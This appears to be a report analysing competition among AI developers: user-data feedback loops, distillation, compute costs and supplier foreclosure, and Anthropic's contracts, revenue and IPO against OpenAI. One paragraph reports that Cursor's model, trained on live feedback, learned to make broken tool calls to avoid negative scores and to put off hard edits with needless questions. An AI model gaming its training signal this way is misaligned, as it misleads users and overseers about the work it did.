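Data from each additional user brings diminishing returns. Schrepel and Pentland, who were worried about market concentration, accepted that the ten-millionth user improves a chatbot less than the first, and that smaller developers may eventually gather enough data to match the leaders' quality. They also noted that a large developer can spend its revenue on exclusive data from websites such as Reddit. That advantage comes from having money, so a small firm with generous investors can have it too.

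Developers can also buy or generate feedback. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) compared casual comments like those users write with precise comments like those an expert reviewer would write. Casual comments raised a model's accuracy on mathematics from 27% to 32.8%, and expert-style comments raised it to 35.3%. Another AI model wrote both sets, so the experiment needed no users. Mathematics is a favourable case because the answers are easy to check, and simulated comments may miss what real people find annoying.

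A follower can even learn from the leader's product by sending the leader's model many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Hopkins and colleagues noted that researchers had already made a rough copy of ChatGPT this way. The answers contain some of what the leader learned from its users, so the follower gets part of the benefit without having the users. Many developers' terms forbid using their outputs to build a competing model, so a cautious firm that respects those terms may gain less from distillation than a less scrupulous rival, and it can still lose its own lead if rivals distill its models.

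Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are another way to catch up. Cursor built *Composer 2.5* on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and trained it further, including on more complex simulated tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its combined capability index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months.

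Other measurements give longer lags. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models were about 7 months behind on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

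Even if open developers lag the leading closed developers by eight months, user data is unlikely to have given the leaders an advantage in general capability that rivals can't overcome. The leaders also have more computing power, so user data explains only part of the lag. However, these tests would miss a lead in tone, reliability or knowledge of a particular customer's work, which user feedback seems most likely to improve.

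### What a firm loses by not training on its users' data

A firm that declines to train on business customers' data probably loses little, because its rivals' contracts often forbid such training. It can still let each customer's version learn from that customer's own use, and so keep the protection from rivals that within-user learning provides.

In consumer chat, a firm that doesn't train on user data gives up a cheap and varied source of feedback. It has to pay reviewers or simulate users instead, and it may be slower to notice when its model irritates people. It could train only on data from users who agree to it. That would give it less data but perhaps most of the benefit, because each additional batch of data helps less than the last.

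A firm that refuses to train on live user data could lose the most ground in coding agents. Programmers show whether they accept an agent's work, and Cursor argues that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person directing the agent. The published gains of 2% to 3% don't show whether improvements from successive rounds of live training add up. If they do, a firm that stays out could fall steadily behind.

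A cautious firm might want to slow this loop even if it has its users' permission. Cursor's model, for example, learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative scores, and to put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions. A developer that tests each version for a week can't release a new one every five hours, but it can collect the same data and train on them in larger batches. Its product would then be about a week behind its data. At μ = 0.7, data lose only about 1% of their value in a week.

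## Can a cautious firm get the computing power it needs from its competitors?

A developer that declines to train on its users' data can pay for a substitute, but there is no substitute for computing power, and companies that make competing models own much of the supply. A cautious firm that loses sales to a faster rival has fewer customers to spread its training costs across, and it may have to rent its chips from that same rival.

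### How size lowers costs

Korinek and Vipra give much more weight to economies of scale than to network effects in explaining why the AI market might concentrate. They cite an estimate that the computing power Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. Adapting a trained model to a field such as health care is a smaller fixed cost, and answering each request costs little by comparison. Economies of scope add to a large developer's advantage, because a rival that serves only one market has to recover all its training costs there.

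Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model, which then processes a quadrillion tokens for customers. That is a billion batches of a million tokens, so training costs $1 per million. A rival spends as much to train an equally good model but processes a tenth as many tokens, so its training cost is $10 per million. If both charge $3 per million tokens and spend $1 of that running the model, the larger developer makes $1 billion after paying for training, and the smaller one loses $800 million.

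A modest loss of customers does far less harm. If the larger developer loses a fifth of its volume because of its caution, its training cost rises from $1 to $1.25 per million tokens. At these prices, it stays profitable until it has lost half its volume.

Price competition uses up that margin. Korinek and Vipra write that in 2024 many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. At a price of $1.50, the larger developer in the example loses $500 million and the smaller one loses $950 million. Neither recovers its training cost, so the survivor is the one with more patient investors or another business to cover its losses. Google and Meta can pay for models with advertising revenue, while a firm that sells only AI needs new investment.

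Cheaper training helps the smaller firm. If it can match the leader's model for $100 million, by distillation or by building on an open-weight model, its training cost falls to $1 per million tokens and its smaller size is no longer a disadvantage. But frontier developers have tended to spend any savings on a bigger model. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier training roughly tripled each year. If spending triples, volume must also triple to keep the training cost per token steady. They thought this pushed the market towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve a market more cheaply than several. But the market was also growing quickly, and they did not predict whether costs or sales would grow faster.

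In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that it spent at least $5.9 billion, or 36% of its revenue, on computing power for training, research and its own use of Claude. A rival with a quarter of that revenue would have to spend $1.46 for every dollar of sales to match that $5.9 billion.

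Size also helps with hiring, because researchers want to work where computing power is plentiful, and a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. Korinek and Vipra also worried that the developer with the best internal models would build the next ones faster and could turn a small lead into a monopoly. Yet they found the frontier open to anyone willing to spend enough. xAI's Grok-2 reached third place on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of the company's founding. Scale protects developers with a great deal of money, including late entrants that can raise it.

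### Suppliers that also compete

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold 61% of the world's cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy, and no other company had more than 4%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, which here gives about 1,350. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated only above 1,800. But these shares cover storage, databases and every other cloud service, and fewer companies can offer tens of thousands of the newest chips in one place.

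NVIDIA had a much tighter hold on chips, with an estimated 98% of data-centre graphics processors in early 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra. Large developers have since found other sources. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as NVIDIA's and AMD's. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, it had to write software to spread work across them. A small developer might struggle to afford that.

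Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, invest in independent developers and sell them computing power. Amazon has put $13 billion into Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, according to Mint's *Explained*. Google has also invested in Anthropic, and its Gemini competes directly with Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft built its AI business around OpenAI and now also sells computing power to Anthropic.

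The same three companies also sell Claude. Many businesses buy it through their existing cloud accounts, and Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came this way. Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of the sales they handled in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis published in Business Standard, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). They also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which a competitor would normally have to guess.

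None of this gives the suppliers a vote on Anthropic's precautions. Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%, and Amazon has no voting rights or board seat. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, that it issues a class of non-voting shares mainly to "strategic business partners". A stake also gives the supplier a reason to want the developer to do well. If Amazon owned the full 12%, its stake would lose 12 cents for every dollar of profit that its own models took from Anthropic.

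### When it pays to hold a rival back

Foreclosure means that a firm uses its control of an input or a sales channel to weaken rivals that depend on it. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) works out when this would be profitable in AI. The supplier is a model developer that sells access to its model and also runs its own application, and the rivals are other companies' applications built on the same model.

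A developer that competes with its own customers can hurt them without cutting its prices below cost. It can answer their requests more slowly, limit how much they may process, or keep new features for itself. If it runs an assistant that chooses between services, it can steer users towards its own. It can also reserve its best model for selected partners.

Besanson shows that the developer gives its own application better service than its rivals' if

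α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is what the developer's own application gains from better service for itself and worse service for rivals. α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the AI model's service. m is the developer's profit on each customer of its application, S is that application's market share, and s is each rival's share. The right side is the access-fee income the developer loses when poor service drives rivals away. p is the fee, ρ is the chance that a rival stays with the developer, η is how strongly that chance responds to service quality, and q is the quality that rivals receive, from 0 to 1. A high fee therefore restrains the developer, because the developer loses that fee for each rival that leaves.

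Suppose α = 0.6, S = 30%, s = 10%, p = 0.2, ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, which makes m about 1.43 in Besanson's equations. If costs lead the developer to give its own application a quality of 0.87, it gives its rivals 0.60. If rivals are twice as ready to leave (η = 1) and market shares stay the same, it gives them 0.87 too.

Most of the gap in this example would remain even if the developer ignored the customers it might win from rivals. It would still give rivals only 0.66, because good service is expensive and earns the developer more in its own application than in fees. Besanson counts the whole gap as discrimination, but a regulator who took it all as evidence of foreclosure would overstate foreclosure more than fourfold.

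Besanson then ranks four companies by their incentive to foreclose, with Google and OpenAI at the top. Microsoft opened its products to several developers' models in March 2026, which limits how far it can steer users to one. Anthropic has little incentive to foreclose in consumer chat but more in coding, where its Claude Code competes with products that other companies build on Claude.

The ranking rests on public adoption figures from April 2026 and considerable judgement. Besanson describes it as a comparison of risks and does not claim to have estimated the quantities in the formula. The equations also include only one supplier, whereas many application companies use routing software to switch between several, which raises η. In the equations, the developer charges each rival a flat fee, but real developers charge by the token. A developer that drove away a rival's users would therefore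 lose some income from that rival even if it stayed, so foreclosure is probably profitable less often than the equations imply.

Besanson also treats reserved models as a separate case because, in April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 generally but limited its more capable Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Limiting access to a dangerous model is a precaution, but it also gives the chosen partners an advantage that rivals can't match by buying more of the ordinary model. To tell precaution from foreclosure, an outsider would need to know how the firm picked its partners and whether it held its own products to the same limits.

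The theory concerns developers and application companies, but a cloud company that makes its own models faces much the same choice about a developer that rents its chips. Computing power accounts for a large share of a model's quality, so α is high, which strengthens the incentive to foreclose. But the enormous fees give the cloud company a reason to keep supplying the developer. Slowing down capacity it had already sold would risk breaching its contract and losing the customer, while declining to sell more would risk much less. Foreclosure would therefore probably look like a refusal of extra capacity or a late delivery, and would be hard to tell from an ordinary shortage.

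### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. This is Anthropic's own account, and there are other possible explanations. Chips were scarce for everyone in 2026, and a cloud company may earn more by using them itself or selling them to somebody else. Showing that the cloud companies held back capacity because Anthropic competes with them would take evidence that they treated it worse than customers who don't, and no such comparison is public.

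The shortage was expensive, whatever its cause. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term computing power in the third quarter and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Most of its supply comes under long-term contracts. These are the five largest signed deals with companies that make competing models or the chips for them, based on Tom's Hardware's review of the contracts in the October filing.

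| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five years from delivery | Only after a default |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
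| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |

Everything here except the SpaceX deal is more or less fixed, so 78% of the total is non-cancelable. Anthropic put the share at about 80% in a September draft that covered $518 billion of spending, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum it promised Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. By the final prospectus in November, total committed infrastructure spending had grown to about $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

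In the September draft, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, with incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It also warned that suppliers could fail to deliver without intending to harm it. Some depend on borrowed money to buy chips, and if lenders withdraw, the computing capacity could come late, cost more or never arrive, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

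The contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel protect it best, because its suppliers can't easily cancel them either. Its deal with SpaceX, whose AI unit makes Claude's direct rival Grok, offers less protection. Once the initial periods end in early 2027, either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX did so, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity for which it expects to be paying about $3.1 billion a month by then.

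Anthropic has been reducing its dependence on rivals. It has contracts worth up to $86 billion with two specialist cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partners will provide land, electricity and data-centre operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself, according to UA.News. So a safety-oriented firm can get computing power without relying wholly on competitors, provided it is already rich enough to commit tens of billions of dollars years ahead.

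### Three developers that left the race

In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a young developer of AI models, and agreed to pay the company $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI, both also young model developers. Korinek and Vipra call these deals acquisitions by proxy and attribute them partly to a growing recognition that rising training costs would leave room for fewer developers.

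The companies did not close, but they lost many of the people who had built their models. This comes close to being shut out of the frontier, one of the three fates described earlier. Korinek and Vipra do not suggest that caution was the reason. The companies' sales and funding didn't keep up with the cost of training, and a careful firm that lost enough customers would be in the same position.

Microsoft had already invested in Inflection when it hired the company's staff. A large supplier can therefore get around limits on its voting rights by recruiting a developer's researchers without buying the developer. Anthropic's public purpose and its trust bind the company but not employees who leave for Google. So far, Anthropic has been protected mostly by its rapid growth in sales and investment, which lets it pay its researchers and rent the chips they use.

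### Whether fixed bills make it harder to slow down

Anthropic owed about $70.7 billion for infrastructure in the twelve months after September 2026, while its revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If caution reduces Anthropic's sales by a tenth, it still has to pay almost the whole bill.

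However, the contracts only require the firm to pay for computing power, not to train new models with it. At least two-thirds of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, while customers wanted more capacity than it could offer. A developer in that position that paused training for three months could use the chips to serve the waiting customers with its existing models, or to run safety tests. Its computing bill would stay the same, and its sales might rise for a while. Unlike a pause in sales, which is always expensive, a pause in training is cheap as long as demand exceeds supply.

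A long pause, however, would eventually hurt sales while the compute bill kept growing. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver everything. That is 27% more than its annualized revenue in October, so the deals in effect commit Anthropic to growing.

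Some of Anthropic's funding also depends on growth. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon will release up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Broadcom has offered to finance $42 billion of the rent on its chips at 9% interest, which is added to the debt. At that rate, a debt doubles in about eight years. A firm that slowed down could therefore lose cheap funding just as its sales weakened.

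Anthropic has a large cash cushion. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, put its cash and readily accessible investments at about $132 billion at the end of June. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its share sale, which raised about $92 billion before fees, and a private sale of shares that the prospectus had put at $26 billion. The total is roughly $250 billion, more than three times the first year's bill. Anthropic could afford several months of caution, and probably a year, but not much longer, because more than $450 billion falls due by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

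Anthropic chose these terms because it expected demand to exceed supply. A developer that wanted to keep the option of slowing down could instead rent more of its chips on short notice, as Anthropic does from SpaceX. It would usually pay more for each unit of computing power, and a rival that supplied the chips could take them back.

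## Have early leads in AI lasted?

Anthropic could take on bills of that size because its sales had overtaken OpenAI's. OpenAI had started earlier, and in spring 2025 it still had about four times as many customers as Anthropic in one large sample of US businesses. A lead protected by lock-in should not disappear within about a year. But this is a single case, and the answer depends on whether the lead is in technology, business customers or consumers.

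### How pioneers fared in other industries

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, mostly consumer goods. Earlier studies had found that pioneers usually kept a large share of their markets. Those studies surveyed only businesses that still existed and relied on their managers to say who had been first, so the data left out failed pioneers and a successful latecomer could call itself a pioneer. Golder and Tellis instead used published accounts of how each market had developed.

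"Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?" (Golder and Tellis, 1993) found that 47% of pioneers, the first firms to sell in a product category, had failed. The average pioneer held 10% of its market, and pioneers led in only 11% of the categories studied. The most successful firms were the early leaders, those with the largest share when a category began to grow quickly, and they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. For example, many people remember Pampers as the first disposable nappy, but a brand called Chux had been on sale for more than two decades when Pampers arrived.

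These figures are only a rough guide to AI. Most of these markets lacked the mechanisms that could make an early lead last. Someone who tries a new brand of nappy, for example, loses almost nothing by switching and gains nothing from the brand's other buyers. The definitions also affect the result. Firms counted as pioneers even if they sold very little, which lowers the pioneers' success rate, while early leaders were successful by definition. The histories also cover decades, whereas ChatGPT is four years old.

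The study still gives a reason to doubt that being first is worth much by itself. It also shows why a comparison has to include the firms that dropped out, so one of AI firms should count Inflection, Adept and Character.AI as well as today's leaders. OpenAI was both pioneer and early leader, since it began selling access to a large language model in 2020 and then led the rapid growth that followed ChatGPT.

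### Technical leads

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, stayed at the top of Epoch AI's combined capability index for about a year. Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed there for about seven weeks.

The count tracks changes in the top model, so it rises when a developer replaces its own best model, even if no rival has caught up. It also doesn't distinguish a one-point lead from a ten-point lead or account for price, speed and reliability. Even so, a developer can no longer expect to rely on one good model for a year, as OpenAI did.

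Short leads both help and hurt a cautious firm. A rival that releases first has to keep improving its models to stay ahead. But if a firm holds back a finished model for seven weeks of testing, the model may no longer lead when it goes on sale, and the firm will have paid for the training but missed the sales that a leading model attracts. Another chance comes soon, since the lead changed 17 times in 28 months, or about once every seven weeks. The harm from missing the lead depends on how many customers make a lasting choice in those weeks.

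### Business customers

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, publishes a monthly index of the share of its US business customers that pay each AI developer. The sample covers more than 85,000 businesses, and a business counts if Ramp sees it pay for an AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). These purchase records are more reliable than survey answers.

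Fewer than 8% of these businesses paid Anthropic in April 2025. A year later 34.4% did, compared with 32.3% for OpenAI, whose share had hardly moved. This was the first time Anthropic had led, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) has later figures for May and July, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) has them for October. The October 2025 figure comes from *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a repost site.

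| Month | Paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| *As published in spring 2026* | | |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| *As published later* | | |
| October 2025 | 16.6% | 40.6% |
| May 2026 | 41% | 39% |
| July 2026 | Almost 44% | About 40% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The two groups of figures are inconsistent. Combining them would mean that both companies gained almost seven points between April and May, and that OpenAI's share rose to 40.6% by October 2025, fell to 32.3% by April and then recovered within a month. Ramp probably changed its method or sample, so only comparisons within each group are reliable. In both groups, Anthropic's share rises steeply while OpenAI's stays level.

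By August OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, credited OpenAI's latest products, which developers liked. He thought high prices and data-storage rules had held back Fable, one of Anthropic's most expensive models, Kitson reports. Anthropic had told users it would keep their data for 30 days. By October OpenAI's recovery showed in spending, which rose 2.1% that month at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, but not in the customer count, where Anthropic gained 1.1 points and OpenAI none.

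Many businesses were buying from both Anthropic and OpenAI in October. That month, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI product. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses paid both. That is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers and 70% of OpenAI's. Anthropic mostly grew by becoming an additional supplier, without needing OpenAI's customers to leave. This helps a firm that arrives late, because persuading a company to add a supplier is easier than persuading it to drop one.

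Ramp's customers include many technology companies, and the index leaves out large corporations that manage their expenses elsewhere. A company that buys Claude through its Amazon account probably appears in the data as an Amazon customer, which would understate Anthropic's share. The same problem affects OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The index also gives a ten-person start-up the same weight as a bank, although Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue.

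Anthropic's top models were also unavailable for a time in the summer of 2026, which gives a crude test of the effects of an absence. Jan Karstens, technology chief at the software company Avantra, says in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) that Anthropic had been ordered to block foreign nationals from those models and could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. He says that teams that had planned for the loss of any supplier barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses still rose between May and October.

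Companies' dependence on their suppliers may explain both facts. In a poll of 500 US executives by Zapier, which sells automation software, 47% said their companies would stop working properly if their main AI supplier cut them off. An outage hurts these customers, but many will wait for it to end. A delayed release hurts them less, since they keep the models they already have. The index would not detect a company moving its main work elsewhere if it kept a small Claude subscription, so the test is better at detecting customers who leave than customers who spend less.

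### Spending and revenue

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates in *2026* (2026), its report on AI in large companies, that Anthropic's share of company spending on access to models through programming interfaces rose from 40% to 55% in a year. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures need checking against another source, such as Ramp's data. In the week to 15 November, Anthropic received 58.7% of Ramp customers' recorded spending on AI computing and OpenAI received 37.2%, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investors' site. Ramp's sample leans towards technology companies, where Claude is popular for coding, but its bias differs from Menlo's, and both sources show Anthropic leading by a wide margin.

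A firm's sales can grow while its market share falls. Menlo estimates that corporate spending on using AI of all kinds grew 5.4-fold in the year. If spending on model access grew as fast, Google's sales more than doubled while its share fell by over half. A cautious firm could likewise lose share for a while and still have more money each year for its next model.

Revenue figures cover all customers worldwide, but the companies calculate them differently. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that an amended filing put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second. OpenAI publishes no accounts, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue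 soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites a person familiar with its finances who put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion.

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly three times that of a year earlier, and Anthropic's was more than twelve times. That puts their revenue in the third quarter of 2025 at more than $3.3 billion for OpenAI and less than $1.5 billion for Anthropic. Within a year, Anthropic went from less than half of OpenAI's quarterly revenue to 70% more.

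Part of this gap comes from accounting. OpenAI's preferred measure, its annualized revenue, includes only sales on its own platform. Adding sales through other companies' platforms would bring it to $61 billion to $63 billion, compared with a little over $80 billion for Anthropic, according to onvista's *OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic would still be about 30% larger than OpenAI, a reversal of their 2025 order.

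Sales at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to follow how well users like their latest models. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled when GPT-6.2 disappointed users. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own forecast for the quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), which republishes a Wall Street Journal article. Anthropic's growth slowed from over 140% to 47% in the third quarter, and thezvi blames a run of Claude models that users disliked. He expects the better-received Opus 5.5 to reverse the slowdown.

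Both explanations are partly guesswork, since OpenAI also cut its prices sharply in those months and thezvi mentions that summer may be a slow season. If they are right, neither firm's customers are loyal enough to stay through several weak models in a row. A cautious firm would suffer more from releasing a mediocre model than from releasing a good one some weeks late.

Anthropic's revenue has also depended on a few buyers. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of it in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer supplied more than 10%, but the top five still accounted for about a quarter, according to ITPro. Those five spent roughly $8 billion, and any of them could move a large part of its work to a rival. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year grew from just over 950 to more than 11,900, so Anthropic's lead now depends on a much broader group of customers than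 in 2025.

### ChatGPT's hold on consumers

OpenAI has kept its lead among consumers. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, about 100 million of whom pay for it, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار* (2026). Google's Gemini app has a billion users, but if that is a monthly count, as such figures often are, its weekly audience is smaller and ChatGPT's lead is wider than it looks.

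User counts don't measure how much people use each product. Someone who asks ChatGPT fifty questions a week and Gemini one counts as one user of each. User counts are also a poor guide to a company's finances. Only about one ChatGPT user in twelve pays, and OpenAI still has to supply computing power for the rest. In the latest quarter, OpenAI's operating loss, including stock-based pay, was about $13.5 billion, more than twenty times Anthropic's.

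ChatGPT kept its users through more than two years in which the best model changed every few weeks, so its lead can't depend on having the best model. A person who asks for a recipe or a polite email will rarely notice a difference between the leading models, and has little reason to look for one. Businesses do notice differences. An engineering team, for example, can run two models on the same task and see which program works. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Menlo calculates that coding and chatbots make up 76% of corporate spending on AI applications, and attributes this to the kinds of work that agents can act on, learn and verify.

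How customers pay also matters. Businesses mostly pay Anthropic for what they use, so it loses revenue immediately when a team switches to another model, even for a month. Consumers on monthly plans have less reason to compare models, and free users have none.

Advertising may strengthen OpenAI's hold on consumers. OpenAI started selling ads in ChatGPT in 2026, and they already bring in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year. Advertisers pay for a large audience, and their money can fund a better free product, which attracts more users. This indirect network effect is weak because users gain nothing from the ads, but a small safety-oriented firm would find it hard to match. Google could match it more easily because it already has both the advertisers and the audience.

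A careful developer is therefore safer selling to businesses. Axios credited Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. But that lead depends heavily on coding, and other kinds of work are growing. Customer-service teams accounted for 13.3% of the spending Ramp classified in October, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects these teams to prefer cheaper and faster models to the most capable ones, which could favour other suppliers.

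### Anthropic's share sale

Investors can keep a slower firm in the race while it catches up, so their demand for Anthropic's shares bears on the exclusion argument. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set nine days earlier, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, passing the previous record of $75 billion, set by SpaceX in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The $92 billion that Anthropic announced the next day probably includes proceeds from extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

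Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, nearly all of which supply it with chips or computing power.

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting the shares it may still have to issue. Investors had discussed a valuation of $2 trillion in early October, before they saw its accounts. The shares closed their first day just above $97, 17% over the offer price, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. They later fell below $83, then recovered to 45% above the offer price by early December.

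The founders and the trust keep control, so new shareholders cannot vote out a cautious management. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes employees poorer and new funding more expensive. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before selling, and the founders up to a year. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

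OpenAI, which had the early lead, now finds it harder to raise money than Anthropic, which followed it. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and it is now struggling to raise up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It has put off its own listing until the first half of 2027. One investor in both companies called OpenAI "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO", according to Freedom Bunker. Still, OpenAI is hardly in danger of disappearing, since it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

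### Whether other firms could do the same

Kharazian wrote in the spring that AI was an industry "where newcomers can disrupt market leaders in a matter of months", and that rapid development was overriding customers' usual loyalty to suppliers. The average price per million tokens on Ramp fell 21% in about a month, which suggests that the leaders don't feel safe from competition. The share of Ramp's businesses using SpaceX's AI rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October, and Kharazian expects a three-way race.

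But spending on models has also become more concentrated. According to Menlo, Anthropic and OpenAI together took 67% of it in 2025 and 86% in 2026. The sum of the squared shares of the three largest firms rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100, far above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. In Ramp's November figures, the two leaders have 96%. The leading firm changed, but fewer firms now have a substantial share. Google lost more than half its share despite having its own chips and cloud and ample money, so wealth alone does not secure a place among the leaders.

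Two firms competing hard can cut prices as quickly as ten, and the evidence fits competition among a few firms better than a market open to anyone. An AI developer in second place has a real chance of becoming first, but one in sixth place has a much smaller chance, whatever its safety policy. A cautious firm that slips that far may not catch up again.

Anthropic was itself early, which limits what its success can show about later entrants. It was already selling Claude in 2023, when Menlo estimates that companies spent $1.7 billion on using AI, less than 1% of the 2026 figure. Anthropic resembles the firms Golder and Tellis call early leaders, which entered after the pioneer but were in place when the market took off. The study's results suggest that such a firm would do well.

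Most of Anthropic's recent growth also seems to have come from customers it already had, and a firm that entered in 2026 had no such customers. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about 13 times that of the previous twelve, while spending by existing customers grew about ninefold, by the measure in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If both figures cover the same customers and periods, about 70% of the revenue came from customers who were already buying a year earlier.

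SpaceX's AI business is the closest example of a later entrant, since xAI began in 2023 and won few business customers until recently. Its progress shows that companies will still try a new supplier. But its parent raised at least $75 billion in June, and Kharazian credits the business with an "immense compute advantage". A safety-oriented newcomer without such a parent would be in a position much more like that of Inflection or Adept.

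## What does safety cost a developer, and do customers repay it?

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales in 2026, the same year it kept a finished model from the public for four months, lost the Pentagon as a customer and postponed training its next flagship. A developer that wants to copy Anthropic needs to know whether it grew in spite of those choices or partly because of them.

The cost of safety is the time, computing power, revenue or capability a developer gives up by taking precautions. Published figures cover only parts of this cost, and most come from Anthropic.

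### Lost time

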